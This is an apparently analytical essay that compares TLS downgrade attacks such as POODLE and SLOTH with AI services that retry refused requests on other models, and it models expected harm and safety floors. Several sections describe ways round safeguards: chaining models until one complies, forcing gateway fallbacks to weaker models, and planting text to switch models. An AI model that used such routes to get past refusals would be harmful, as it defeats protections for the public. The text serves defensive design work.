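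The browser could not distinguish a handshake that failed because of a faulty server or a bad network from one that an attacker had blocked. A man in the middle could therefore block every handshake above SSL 3.0 and let the SSL 3.0 handshake through. Even if both sides supported TLS 1.2, the Finished check on that handshake succeeded because nobody had altered its messages.

SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks and fills up the last block with padding, whose final byte gives the padding's length. SSL 3.0's check against tampering doesn't cover the padding. An attacker can use a script on a malicious web page to make the victim's browser send requests that contain a login cookie. The attacker then replaces the padding block in each request with a copy of an encrypted block from the cookie. The server usually rejects the result, but about once in 256 tries the last byte decrypts to the expected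 value, and the server's acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie. A 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests.

SSL 3.0 had been obsolete for nearly 15 years by then. ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), a blog post by a Google engineer, argues that the flaw should have been an academic curiosity, but the retries made it widely usable. Netcraft's *Google's POODLE affects oodles* estimated that 97 per cent of encrypted web servers were vulnerable.

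### A marker for retries

*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) repairs this without removing the retries. When a browser retries with a lower version, it adds a marker to its list of cipher suites. The marker doesn't stand for a real suite, and older servers ignore it. If an updated server receives the marker and supports a higher version than the browser offered, the retry was unnecessary, and the server ends the connection with an alert.

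Suppose a browser and a server both support TLS 1.2, and an attacker blocks the first handshake. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and the marker, and the server refuses because it could have used TLS 1.2. If the server supports nothing above TLS 1.0, the browser retries with lower versions until it reaches TLS 1.0, and the server accepts the connection despite the marker. An attacker can't delete the marker without being detected, because the Finished check covers the message that contains it.

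The alert doesn't prove that anyone attacked, since a network fault can cause the same retry. If a browser uses retries to get past such faults, Moeller and Langley advise that it respond to the alert by trying its highest version again. After an accidental downgrade, the two sides then return to the highest version they both support.

The marker protects a connection only if both sides use it. It also can't protect data that a browser sends early under False Start, before the handshake is complete. Chrome and Google's servers had used the marker since February 2014, months before Google published the POODLE attack. The IETF, which publishes the TLS standards, made the marker obsolete in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021), along with the old versions that browsers had been falling back to.

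### How Anthropic's fallback works

Anthropic's service for developers can retry a declined request within a single call. It works as follows.

1. The developer switches fallback on, and either accepts Anthropic's recommended models or lists up to three permitted ones in order.
2. A safety classifier declines the request, before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. The service records the category, such as cybersecurity or biology.
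3. The service runs the same request on the recommended model for that category, or on the first model in the developer's list. Some categories have no recommended model, and there the refusal stands under the default setting.
4. The second model applies its own safeguards. If its classifier also declines, the service tries the next model in the developer's list or returns the last refusal.
5. The response names the model that answered, and the service stores that choice for later turns of the conversation.

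The list of permitted fallback models sets a minimum standard. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. The list doesn't limit developers who write their own retry, since they can send the declined text to another model as a new request. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, this is the only kind of retry available.

An attacker who can only disrupt the network or overload the service can deny someone an answer but cannot use this fallback to move the request to a weaker model, so the method POODLE used does not work here. If the first model is overloaded or the developer has reached a usage limit, Anthropic returns the error and does not try a second model. If the second model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal.

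Flagged content triggers the fallback, so the attacker needs to get text into the request. A user can write it directly, and a third party can plant it in material that gets added to the request. In the POODLE attack, by contrast, the man in the middle could force a retry without writing anything the server would read.

### An hour on the second model

After a fallback, Anthropic's service sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. The flagged text is still part of the conversation, so the first model's classifier would probably decline every turn if the service kept trying it, and the developer would pay for some of those attempts.

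The service identifies the conversation by a fingerprint of its earlier messages, so other conversations are unaffected. It applies the stored choice only to requests with fallback switched on, and it may try the first model again at any time. In Claude's apps, a user can switch back to the first model, but Anthropic warns that the original text may then trigger another fallback.

One planted passage can therefore change which model answers for many turns, including turns unrelated to the passage. The first response after a refusal contains a marker where the second model takes over, but later turns that go straight to the second model have no marker. A developer has to check the model's name or the usage record to notice the switch.

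Some browsers similarly stored the highest protocol version a server seemed to support, so one forced failure could affect later connections. Moeller and Langley require a browser to delete that record when it receives the alert about an unnecessary retry. Anthropic's stored choice of model expires, but the company's documentation describes no signal that cancels it early after a false alarm.

A model can also refuse partway through an answer. If the developer is receiving the answer as the model writes it, the second model continues from the text the first one produced. By then the first model, which is more capable, may have supplied the difficult opening steps. The answer would then be more useful to an attacker than anything the second model could write from scratch, which would raise the expected harm. If the developer receives the whole answer at once, the service avoids this problem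 by discarding the partial text and having the second model start over.

### Why some refusals cost money

Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to refusals involving biology, the development of frontier language models, and attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which were the categories with few false alarms as of September 2026.

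Charging for refused requests makes trial and error more expensive. Suppose an attacker's program tries variations of a request at 1 cent each, and the classifier misses one in 2,000. If refusals were free, each request that got through would cost 1 cent. With the charge, it costs about $20, because the attacker also pays for the 1,999 failures. A well-funded attacker could afford that, but the cost rises as the classifier misses fewer attempts.

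Cybersecurity refusals are free if they come before any output. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 to expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security work, so charging for these refusals would mostly affect honest developers. But without a charge, there is no financial deterrent in a category where Anthropic considers its models especially dangerous. Free refusals still count towards a developer's usage limits, which slows repeated attempts.

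Retrying a refused request on another model adds a cost in long conversations. A model normally stores the conversation to avoid reprocessing it on each turn, and the second model has to build its own copy. Anthropic refunds developers this extra cost for most models.

### OpenAI's changing approach

OpenAI used automatic fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its own risk policy. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* said that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and might affect legitimate security work.

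According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide for developers, Codex sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and showed the user a notice. After repeated flags, it sent all requests from that account to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. OpenAI may have added the notices after the switching began. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted what appears to be a statement from OpenAI that it planned to add them.

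The guide adds that GPT-5.2 was stricter about security topics. If so, the switch lowered both the chance of a harmful answer and how useful such an answer would be, whereas Anthropic's fallbacks can lower one and raise the other. The guide gives no measured refusal rates, so this is weaker evidence than a test of both models.

Restricting a whole account also limits repeated attempts, because an attacker who keeps triggering the classifier loses the better model altogether. But it makes false alarms more harmful. The guide cites a developer who was flagged while reorganising the user interface of their own program, and lists ordinary work on logins, cookies and network protocols among the common triggers. An attacker could in principle plant text that repeatedly triggers the classifier, so that the victim loses the better model for unrelated work too.

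When an extra safety check delayed an answer from GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the user choose whether to switch to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that did not use that check but kept OpenAI's other safeguards. The user could switch before the check finished, so this was more a way around a pending decision than a fallback after a refusal.

An attacker could use planted text to trigger the offer to switch to Luna, the faster model, but could not accept the offer that way. A hostile user could accept it every time, and then only Luna's lower capability and its other safeguards would limit the harm. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes only a delay followed by an answer or a block. It doesn't mention the faster model or explain whether OpenAI withdrew the offer.

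### What happens with GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that either stop an answer or let it continue, and do not pass the request to another model.

One set of classifiers examines the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing harmful and ends if it does. A false alarm therefore delays the answer, but the user keeps the model they chose.

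OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious policy for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Under this policy, Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that have both defensive and offensive uses. This lowers the chance of a harmful answer without switching to another model, but any harmful answer that gets through still comes from an equally capable model. OpenAI can also restrict an account's access to advanced capabilities or close the account.

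Another monitor checks for signs that Astra is acting outside the user's instructions, which could happen after it reads planted text. If the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT or Codex users may be asked to review the action, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In software connected directly to OpenAI's models, the task stops because there is no user to ask.

Developers who connect their own software can also lose access for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that requests then return an error. The restriction can cover a whole organisation if the developer hasn't given each user a separate identifier. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

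### Gateways that try another company's model

If a request goes through a gateway, another company's model may still answer it after OpenAI or Anthropic blocks it. A developer can give the gateway a list of models from several companies, and the gateway tries the next one when one fails. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* says the service will do this if the first model's providers are down, have reached a usage limit, or "refuse to reply due to content moderation". Its example lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed by MythoMax L2 13B, a model from a different developer.

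Other gateways offer the same service. Infron AI's *Model Fallbacks* lists a moderation refusal among the triggers, and its example falls back from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to a Grok model from xAI and then to a Qwen model from Alibaba. According to its own *Model Fallbacks*, TheRouter.ai also tries other models after a moderation refusal until one completes the request.

These lists don't specify a fallback model for each category, as Anthropic's recommendations do. A request that Claude Sonnet refuses because of biological risk goes to the same second model as one that failed because of a power cut. The company that provides the second model designed its safeguards for that model, and it can't know that another company's model has just refused the request unless the gateway passes that information on.

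Gateways can also be attacked the way POODLE attacked TLS, by causing failures that trigger a fallback. By default, OpenRouter switches to the next model after any error, including downtime, a usage limit or an input that is too long. Infron AI lists an unusually slow response among its triggers. If a public chatbot falls back from a well-safeguarded model to a poorly safeguarded one, an attacker could send enough requests to exhaust the chatbot's allowance on the first model, and everyone else's requests would then go to the second. An attacker could also redirect a single user's request by planting a file that exceeds the first model's input limit.

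If every model on the developer's fallback list is equally well safeguarded in the relevant category, such an attack only switches the attacker to another supplier. Developers can also omit the list and accept occasional errors.

Whether a refusal triggers the next model depends on how the first model's provider reports it. OpenAI returns an error when it blocks suspicious cybersecurity activity, so a gateway that retries after any error would probably send the request to the next model. Anthropic reports a classifier's refusal as a successful response and warns developers that systems that monitor for errors will miss it, so a gateway would need to check for these refusals specifically. A refusal that the model writes in its own words also counts as a completed answer, and a simple gateway would return it to the user.

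OpenRouter includes the model's name in the response, so the user can find out afterwards which model answered. But many people use gateways through someone else's application, and they see the name only if the developer chooses to show it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

The worst case is a chain that continues until some model complies. A developer could build one by checking each answer for refusals, including polite ones. If model i complies with a harmful request with probability pᵢ, and the models refuse independently, then

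chance that some model complies = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a chain has three models that comply with 2, 10 and 40 per cent of harmful requests (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). The chance that all three refuse is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.53, so the chain complies 47 per cent of the time. The first model's strong safeguards hardly matter, because its refusal only passes the request to the next model.

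To get the expected harm, each model's contribution has to be weighted by the usefulness of its answer and by the chance that the chain gets that far. Suppose the three models' answers have a usefulness of 100, 60 and 10:

| Model | Chance that the chain reaches it | Chance that it complies | Usefulness | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.98 | 0.10 | 60 | 5.9 |
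| Third | 0.88 | 0.40 | 10 | 3.5 |

The total is 11.4, compared with 2.0 for the first model alone. The second model refuses far more often than the third, but it adds the most harm because its answers are six times as useful.

Real models don't refuse independently, since most of them will refuse a blatant request. If the first and second models comply only with requests that the next model in the chain would also accept, the chain's compliance rate falls from 47 to 40 per cent, the rate of the most compliant model. Dependence matters more when the models have similar compliance rates. A chain of five models that each comply with 10 per cent of requests would comply with 41 per cent if they were independent, but only 10 per cent if they all accepted exactly the same requests.

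### A classifier followed by a fallback

Anthropic's fallback needs a different formula, because a model's own written refusal ends the process. Only a classifier's refusal leads to the second model. Let d be the chance that the classifier declines a harmful request, c₁ the chance that the first model complies if the request gets through, and c₂ the chance that the second model complies after a decline, taking its own classifier into account. Then

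chance of a harmful answer = (1 − d)c₁ + d·c₂

If the service refused every flagged request outright, the second term would be zero. If it had no classifier and the first model treated flagged and unflagged requests alike, the chance would be c₁.

Suppose d is 0.90, c₁ is 0.20, c₂ is 0.30, and the first model's answers have a usefulness of 100. The last two columns show the expected harm if the second model is much less useful and if it is nearly as useful.

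| Arrangement | Chance of a harmful answer | Expected harm, second model's usefulness 10 | Expected harm, second model's usefulness 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0.20 | 20 | 20 |
| Classifier, then refusal | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Classifier, then second model | 0.29 | 4.7 | 23.6 |

The fallback produces more harmful answers than using no classifier, because the second model is more compliant than the first. It is still much safer than no classifier if those answers are of little use. The two arrangements are equally safe when c₂ times the second model's usefulness equals c₁ times the first's, which here means a usefulness of about 67.

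Comparing the fallback to having no classifier overstates its benefit, because classifiers tend to catch the most obvious requests, which the first model would often have refused anyway. If that model complied with only 5 per cent of the flagged requests, the expected harm without a classifier would be 6.5 instead of 20, not far above the 4.7 with a fallback. Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 found that fallback models answered some requests that the stronger model would have refused.

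OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 give an idea of how much two current models can differ in refusing harmful requests. OpenAI sent Astra and GPT-6 Luna jailbreaks written to defeat earlier GPT models, with the production classifiers switched off. On the most severe biology requests, Astra failed to refuse 1.8 per cent and Luna 27.0 per cent. If OpenAI passed Astra's flagged requests to Luna, this would be safer than having no classifier only if Luna's harmful answers were less than one-fifteenth as useful to an attacker as Astra's. On cybersecurity requests, the failure rates were 8.5 and 12.5 per cent, so Luna's answers would only have to be less than about two-thirds as useful. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and the failure rates would be lower in ordinary use.

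Plain refusal always gives the lowest expected harm in this calculation, since it removes the second term, but it also turns away honest users. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of those and 2 per cent of the rest. It then flags 1,998 harmless requests, and plain refusal blocks them all. A fallback can answer most of them, but the second model also gives about 27 more harmful answers. If each has a usefulness of 10, that adds 270 units of expected harm, compared with 200 from the requests the classifier missed. Whether a fallback is worthwhile depends mostly on what a unit of harm is. A fallback might be reasonable for routine code but unacceptable for help with a biological weapon.

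### Would a retry marker help?

Applied literally, the TLS rule would rule out fallback between models. A TLS server rejects a marked retry if it could have offered something better. Anthropic's first model is normally still available after its classifier declines a request, so the service would have to reject the retry, which has the same result as a plain refusal.

The TLS marker also gives the server new information, that an earlier attempt failed. A provider that runs both models already knows this, but the second model may not have this information, since it receives the same request as the first. Anthropic records the handover in the conversation to keep track of which model wrote what, but doesn't describe the record as a reason for the second model to be more careful.

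A marker could serve that purpose. In the example above, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful overall, compared with 90 of the 2,088 flagged requests, or about 4 per cent. A flag therefore justifies more caution, but not refusing everything, since 96 per cent of flagged requests are harmless. If the marker lowered the second model's compliance with harmful requests from 30 to 10 per cent, the harm added by the fallback would fall from 270 units to 90. If it also made the model refuse 15 per cent of the harmless flagged requests, about 300 honest users would get no answer. Astra's stricter policy, which OpenAI applies to higher-risk accounts, shows that developers can train a model to adjust its caution in this way, but nobody has published a test of the same idea on individual retries.

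The second model would need a more specific marker to handle planted text. If the attacker's aim was to prevent a summary, refusing the user's harmless request for one would achieve it. A marker identifying the file that set off the classifier could instead lead the model to ignore any instructions in that file.

When the fallback model belongs to another company, a gateway could add a marker showing that another model had declined the request and in which category, which the second company would not otherwise know. This works only if the sender is honest. In TLS, the browser adds the marker to protect itself, but a hostile developer who wants harmful help would leave it out, and the second company would see an ordinary first request. The marker could still protect the users of an honest developer's application, including from planted text.

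Moeller and Langley's advice about network faults may be more useful to AI services than the marker itself. They say a browser should return to its highest protocol version when it learns that a retry was unnecessary. An AI service could similarly re-examine a flagged request and return it to the first model if the flag was a mistake. Astra's pause works roughly like this. Such a check before a fallback would spare honest users an hour on a weaker model, and an attacker trying to force a switch with harmless text would have to fool the second check as well.

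## Setting a minimum standard for every permitted model

A service can limit the damage from a bad choice of model by excluding, in advance, any model that falls below a minimum safety standard. TLS engineers do the same with encryption, setting a minimum standard that every option must meet regardless of the request. Even an attacker who fully controls the choice can then select only from the permitted options.

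### Minimum standards in TLS

Before Logjam, Safari accepted Diffie–Hellman primes as short as 16 bits, according to Adrian and colleagues. After their warning, browser makers began raising the minimum to about 1,024 bits. Mozilla's *Mitigating Logjam* (2015) gave Firefox's new minimum as 1,023 bits. OpenSSL (2015), which makes a widely used encryption library, raised its minimum to 768 bits in its next release and planned to require 1,024 soon after.

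A client can enforce such a minimum by itself by measuring the prime that the server sends and closing the connection if the prime is too short. It doesn't need to know whether anyone has edited its list of suites, because Logjam's 512-bit prime fails the check either way. Honest servers with short primes also fail the check. Firefox users who tried to reach one got an error message instead of the site, though Mozilla said only a small number of servers had this problem.

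*Recommendations for Secure Use of Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Sheffer, Saint-Andre and Fossati, 2022) sets out the IETF's current advice, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". It forbids SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1. It also forbids any cipher suite with less than 112 bits of security, so the best known attack on a permitted suite must take at least about 2¹¹² steps. Diffie–Hellman primes and the RSA keys in server certificates must be at least 2,048 bits long. Adrian and colleagues estimated that the advance computation for a 2,048-bit prime would be about a billion times harder than for a 1,024-bit one.

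The minimum standard also depends on what people still use. Sheffer and colleagues continued to allow TLS 1.2 because many programs couldn't yet use TLS 1.3, and they thought dropping the older version would harm security more than help it.

A prime's length turned out to be an incomplete test of its security. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) bans prime-based Diffie–Hellman from TLS 1.2, whatever the prime's length. (The elliptic-curve version, which uses different mathematics, is still allowed.) The server chooses the prime, and some long primes have a hidden structure that makes them easier to attack. Checking for this structure takes too much computation to do during a handshake. Clients can't insist on a list of known good primes either, because many operators generate their own. They do so partly because the Logjam research suggested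 new primes for servers that had to stay at 1,024 bits, so that one advance computation would not break them all. Clients therefore had no practical way to enforce a minimum standard for this method, and the IETF removed it.

A published minimum standard also protects only those who apply it. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) examined 5,982 configurations that used TLS and found that 21.8 per cent still allowed TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Some of these configurations came from archived code repositories, so the share among live servers may be lower.

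### Mail that continues without encryption

Mail servers often connect without encryption and then ask to upgrade the connection to TLS. Alashwali and Rasmussen note that a high percentage of the servers that can encrypt will "fail open", meaning they send the mail as plain text if the upgrade fails for any reason. An attacker can therefore prevent encryption by corrupting the command that requests the upgrade. They cite a scan that found evidence of corrupted commands at more than 41,000 mail servers. This is not a count of attacks, because some security products corrupt the command to inspect the mail, but the mail loses its encryption in either case.

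Minimum versions and key lengths don't help here, because the connection never reaches TLS. They can even make matters worse. Suppose one mail server refuses anything below TLS 1.2 and the other supports only TLS 1.0. The upgrade fails and the mail travels as plain text, whereas without the minimum the servers would have used old and imperfect encryption. Sheffer and colleagues warn that their recommendations may be too strict where encryption is optional, for this reason.

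A minimum standard therefore needs a rule for what happens when no option meets it. Where a protocol offers only the upgrade method, Sheffer and colleagues require administrators to forbid plain text. A website can also send browsers an instruction, called HSTS, to use only encrypted connections to that site in future. Only 38.2 per cent of the configurations in *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* included it.

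An AI service needs the same kind of rule. It fails open if it sends a request to whatever model is available, or if it passes a file as safe because the check didn't finish. If it refuses the request, an attacker can still block the answer but can't get the request sent to a weaker model. Refusing has a drawback similar to the one in mail, since a user who gets no answer may take the same work to another company's model with worse safeguards.

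### A floor for models

Let M be the set of models that the router can choose from. A floor leaves the router alone and shrinks the set. For each risk category k, the operator tests every model with harmful requests and records s_k(m), the share for which model m withholds harmful help. This is one minus the attack success rate. The operator then sets a minimum, f_k. The permitted models for that category are

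P_k = {m in M : s_k(m) ≥ f_k}

A separate piece of code applies the rule after the router has chosen. If the request belongs to category k and the router's choice is not in P_k, the code substitutes a permitted model, or refuses the request if there is none. A request in two categories needs a model in both sets.

Text that fools the router can't change the list. The most an attacker can do is steer every request to the permitted model with the weakest safeguards, so for a single request

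chance of a harmful answer ≤ 1 − f_k

If f_k is 0.95, the chance is at most 5 per cent, even if the attacker fully controls the router. This assumes that the service recognises the category and that the model performs as well against the attacker as it did in the tests.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *False Floors* when they consider cost. They found cascades that cost less than the safest single model and did no more harm. But they warn that this holds only if attackers can't influence the routing, or if the model that attackers can force the system to use is itself safe.

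*ROPE* (2026) tests a floor of this kind in a defence against planted text. Its router is a language model that sets rules for which sources an agent may take information from when it acts. A fixed policy supplies the default rules, and a "clamp" discards any change by the router that would loosen them. When the clamp was on, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers, which ranged from Opus 4.8 to much less capable models. This is good evidence that a floor can make up for a poor router, although the test used a fixed set of attacks and the router chose rules instead of models.

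### The price of a floor

In an invented example, a service has four models:

| Model | Cost per request | Attack success rate, cybersecurity | Attack success rate, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 cents | 30% | 20% |
| B | 0.5 cents | 4% | 12% |
| C | 1.0 cent | 8% | 2% |
| D | 3.0 cents | 3% | 1% |

The operator sets the floor at 0.95 for cybersecurity and 0.97 for biology. Only B and D may then answer cybersecurity requests, and only C and D may answer biology requests. B costs less than C but has better safeguards in cybersecurity, so a single ranking by price or quality would not produce these lists.

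Without a floor, the router sends 70 per cent of requests to A, 15 per cent to B, 10 per cent to C and 5 per cent to D. Suppose 2 per cent of requests concern cybersecurity and another 1 per cent concern biology, and the router splits them in the same proportions. When the router picks a model that is not permitted, the service uses the cheapest permitted model that is more expensive than the one picked. The last two columns of the next table show the attack success rate if an attacker controls the router completely.

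| Rule | Cost of 100,000 requests | Worst case, cybersecurity | Worst case, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | $465 | 30% | 20% |
| Each floor applies to its own category | $480 | 4% | 2% |
| Both floors apply to every request | $3,000 | 3% | 1% |

Setting a separate minimum standard for each risky category adds only 3 per cent to the bill, because few requests fall into those categories. Applying both standards to every request removes the need to identify its category, but only model D meets both, and the bill is more than six times as high.

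*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) found the same trade-off with real models. Its router had to meet a standard for answer quality. The average cost fell as the researchers relaxed this standard, because the router could use the cheapest model more often. Safety was only one of six qualities in the standard, which also covered clarity and conciseness, so the results don't show how much a minimum standard for safety alone would cost.

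A minimum safety standard can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. In a pool of 44 models, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A model that refused everything would meet any floor on s_k, so the operator also has to measure how often each model refuses ordinary requests.

### Anthropic's list of permitted models

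Anthropic's list of permitted fallback models is an example of a minimum standard in use. Anthropic enforces the list itself, so no request can add a model to it.

The list guarantees that an automatic retry reaches only models Anthropic has approved for that purpose. If no permitted model answers, the developer gets a refusal, so the system fails closed.

Anthropic's list of permitted fallback models doesn't guarantee any particular level of safeguards. It names the models but doesn't give their failure rates, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model had to meet. The list is also the same for every category of request. Fable 5.1's flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 by default, but Anthropic also permits Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5.1, and a developer could choose it for all categories. The list applies only to retries, so it doesn't affect which model a developer or user picks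 in the first place.

Unlike the formal floor, Anthropic's approach also accounts for capability. An operator could add capability to the floor by limiting expected harm, p × u, instead of the attack success rate alone. That would suit weapons and cyberattacks, but a limit on the success rate is better for planted text, where capability often matters little.

### One filter for every model

Adversa AI recommends a different kind of minimum, a "universal safety filter" that checks the output of every model. An attacker then can't avoid the filter by steering a request to another model. Adversa AI reports no tests of such a filter, so it's unclear how much it would help.

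The answer depends on what the filter catches among the harmful answers that a model has already given. If that share is c, then

attack success rate with filter = attack success rate without it × (1 − c)

If c is 0.9, model A's rates in the example fall from 30 and 20 per cent to 3 and 2 per cent. All four models then meet both floors, so the service could go back to its original routing for $465 plus the cost of the filter. If c is only 0.5, A's rates are 15 and 10 per cent, and it fails both. A test on plainly worded harmful requests would probably overstate c, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

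Checks around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Bhatti and Vaddina analysed tests with planted text in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time without a defence and 6.8 per cent with the strongest one. They conclude that operators should compare combinations of model and defence. The term s_k(m) in the formal floor should therefore describe the model with its usual checks switched on.

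Using the same filter on every model doesn't make them equally safe. If c is the same for all of them, A still gives ten times as many harmful cybersecurity answers as D. An attacker who finds a way past the filter can also use the same method against every model.

Using the same filter on every model makes its strictness hard to set. A filter strict enough for the most capable model would block some harmless cybersecurity work on less capable models, where the danger is smaller. Loosening it to suit the least capable model would let too much through on the most capable one. This is a good reason to set a common minimum filter and add stricter checks on some models.

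### Measuring safeguards

A client can measure the length of a prime exactly, and estimates of the security that length provides change slowly. Sheffer and colleagues note that a proposed code-breaking machine would reduce a 2,048-bit prime from 112 bits of security to about 92, which would still leave an attacker with an enormous amount of work. According to Aviram, the longest prime for which anyone has publicly done the computation Logjam requires has 795 bits.

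An operator can only estimate a model's safeguards from a sample of requests. Suppose model B's 4 per cent failure rate in cybersecurity comes from 8 failures in 200 tests. The true rate could easily be from 2 to 8 per cent, so B might not meet the floor. The operator would need about 2,000 tests with the same failure rate to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

More tests of the same kind don't protect against new attacks. A jailbreak published after testing could raise B's rate from 4 to 40 per cent without any change to the model, and B would still be on the operator's list of permitted models. The operator has to repeat the tests as new attacks appear and remove models that no longer pass.

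New kinds of request cause a similar problem. Bhatti and Vaddina used results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests to pick the model that did best in some categories, then checked how it did in the others. On average, it gave harmful answers to 11.3 per cent of the new requests, although for each new group of categories at least one model gave none. When the new requests came from the same categories as the old ones, the chosen model was only about 3 percentage points worse than the best one.

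The size of this effect is uncertain. When only one of the two automated judges was used, the 11.3-point gap shrank to 1.2 points. In comparisons between two models, leaving out copyright requests removed about three-quarters of the effect. Only three of the seven sets of tests met the researchers' preset standard for a clear effect. The results are still a reason not to rely on a minimum standard set for one category, such as biology, to cover requests in a category that nobody has tested.

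A router can allow for errors in its estimates by aiming somewhat above the required standard, as the router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* did. A version without this margin was cheaper but almost never met the standard.

### Recognising the category

A minimum standard for cybersecurity requests applies only if the service recognises that a request concerns cybersecurity. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that depends on recognition in the same way. A recogniser sends each suspicious input to one or more specialist safety checks, and inputs it classifies as safe skip all of them. If it makes a mistake, a harmful request can get less scrutiny than it would from a single general check.

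If the recogniser in the example misses 10 per cent of harmful cybersecurity requests and the attacker steers those to model A, the worst-case attack success rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30, or 6.6 per cent. This is above the 5 per cent maximum that the floor was supposed to guarantee. If the attacker finds a disguise that always works, the rate is 30 per cent, the same as with no floor.

Setting a lower floor for all requests, alongside the stricter floors for requests that the service recognises, limits this damage. Suppose every model must withhold harmful help at least 85 per cent of the time in both categories. This excludes A and raises the bill from $480 to $683. With a 10 per cent miss rate, the attacker's worst-case success rate falls to 4.4 per cent. Even an attacker who fools the recogniser every time succeeds only 8 per cent of the time, because C is now the weakest model available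 for cybersecurity.

A service can identify some categories of request without judging their content. It usually knows whether a request includes a web page, an email or a file from outside. It can require any model that handles such requests to meet a minimum standard of resistance to planted text, and an attacker can't avoid this requirement by changing the wording.

### More than one permitted model

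The floor limits the chance of a harmful answer from one request to one model, but an attacker who can try every permitted model may have a higher chance of getting one. In the example, B and D are each within the 5 per cent limit for cybersecurity, but someone who sends the same request to both will get a harmful answer from at least one 6.9 per cent of the time if the models fail independently. Repeated attempts raise the chance further, so the operator also needs to limit each user's attempts.

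### Who sets the number

The IETF publishes a minimum for TLS, 112 bits of security, and explains its reasons. No equivalent exists for AI models, and a figure such as 95 per cent can sound stricter than it is. If a service receives 1,000 harmful biology requests in a year, a floor of 97 per cent allows up to 30 harmful answers. To expect no more than one, the operator would need a floor of 99.9 per cent, which none of the four models meets. Showing that a model meets that floor would take about 3,000 test requests without a failure.

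Lowering a floor slightly can save a lot of money. If both floors apply to every request, lowering the one for cybersecurity from 0.95 to 0.92 lets the service use C as well as D. This cuts the bill from $3,000 to $1,100 but raises the worst-case attack success rate in cybersecurity from 3 to 8 per cent. The operator keeps the savings, while potential victims of cyberattacks bear most of the added risk.

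A browser maker that thinks the IETF's minimum standard for TLS is too low can set a higher one and refuse connections that don't meet it. Customers of an AI service can set a higher minimum only if the provider lets them. Anthropic gives developers some of this control by letting them name a single fallback model that they have tested themselves, or leave fallback off and accept the refusal.

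## Binding the choice of model to the record of the conversation

A minimum standard limits the damage from a bad choice of model, but it doesn't reveal whether anyone interfered with the choice. TLS detects interference by having the client and server compare their records of the handshake, a method called transcript binding. An AI service could similarly provide a signed record of what the customer asked for and which model answered. This could expose a dishonest gateway, but it could not stop a hostile user, who can seek harmful help without altering anyone's messages.

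### Transcript checks in TLS

SSL 2.0 had no check on the handshake, and Logjam got past the Finished check that SSL 3.0 introduced. The Finished check also fails if an attacker can give two different sets of messages the same hash, because it compares hashes of the messages instead of the messages themselves.

*Transcript Collision Attacks* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) describes a family of attacks that do this, called SLOTH. The attacks exploit weak hashes, which many engineers had thought were safe in a handshake. Finding a message that matches one particular N-bit hash takes about 2ᴺ attempts, while finding any two messages that share a hash takes only about the square root of that number. Engineers assumed that the fresh random numbers in each handshake forced attackers to do the harder task, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts for MD5, an old 128-bit hash. But a man in the middle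 can edit messages in both directions and so controls part of each side's record. With that control and the known flaws in MD5, the attack takes about 2³⁹ attempts.

A SLOTH downgrade works as follows.

1. The client sends its first message. The attacker holds it back and computes two blocks of filler, to go in fields whose contents the recipients ignore.
2. The attacker sends the server an altered version that offers only a weak suite and contains one of the blocks.
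3. The server replies. The attacker sends the client an altered reply that contains the other block, with the server's real reply packed in after it.
4. The client and server have now seen different messages with the same hash:

Hash(client's real message, altered reply) = Hash(altered message, server's real reply)

The attacker doesn't change the rest of the handshake, so the later hashes match too and both Finished checks succeed. Unlike in Logjam, the attacker doesn't have to work out the master secret while the client waits, and can break the weak encryption afterwards.

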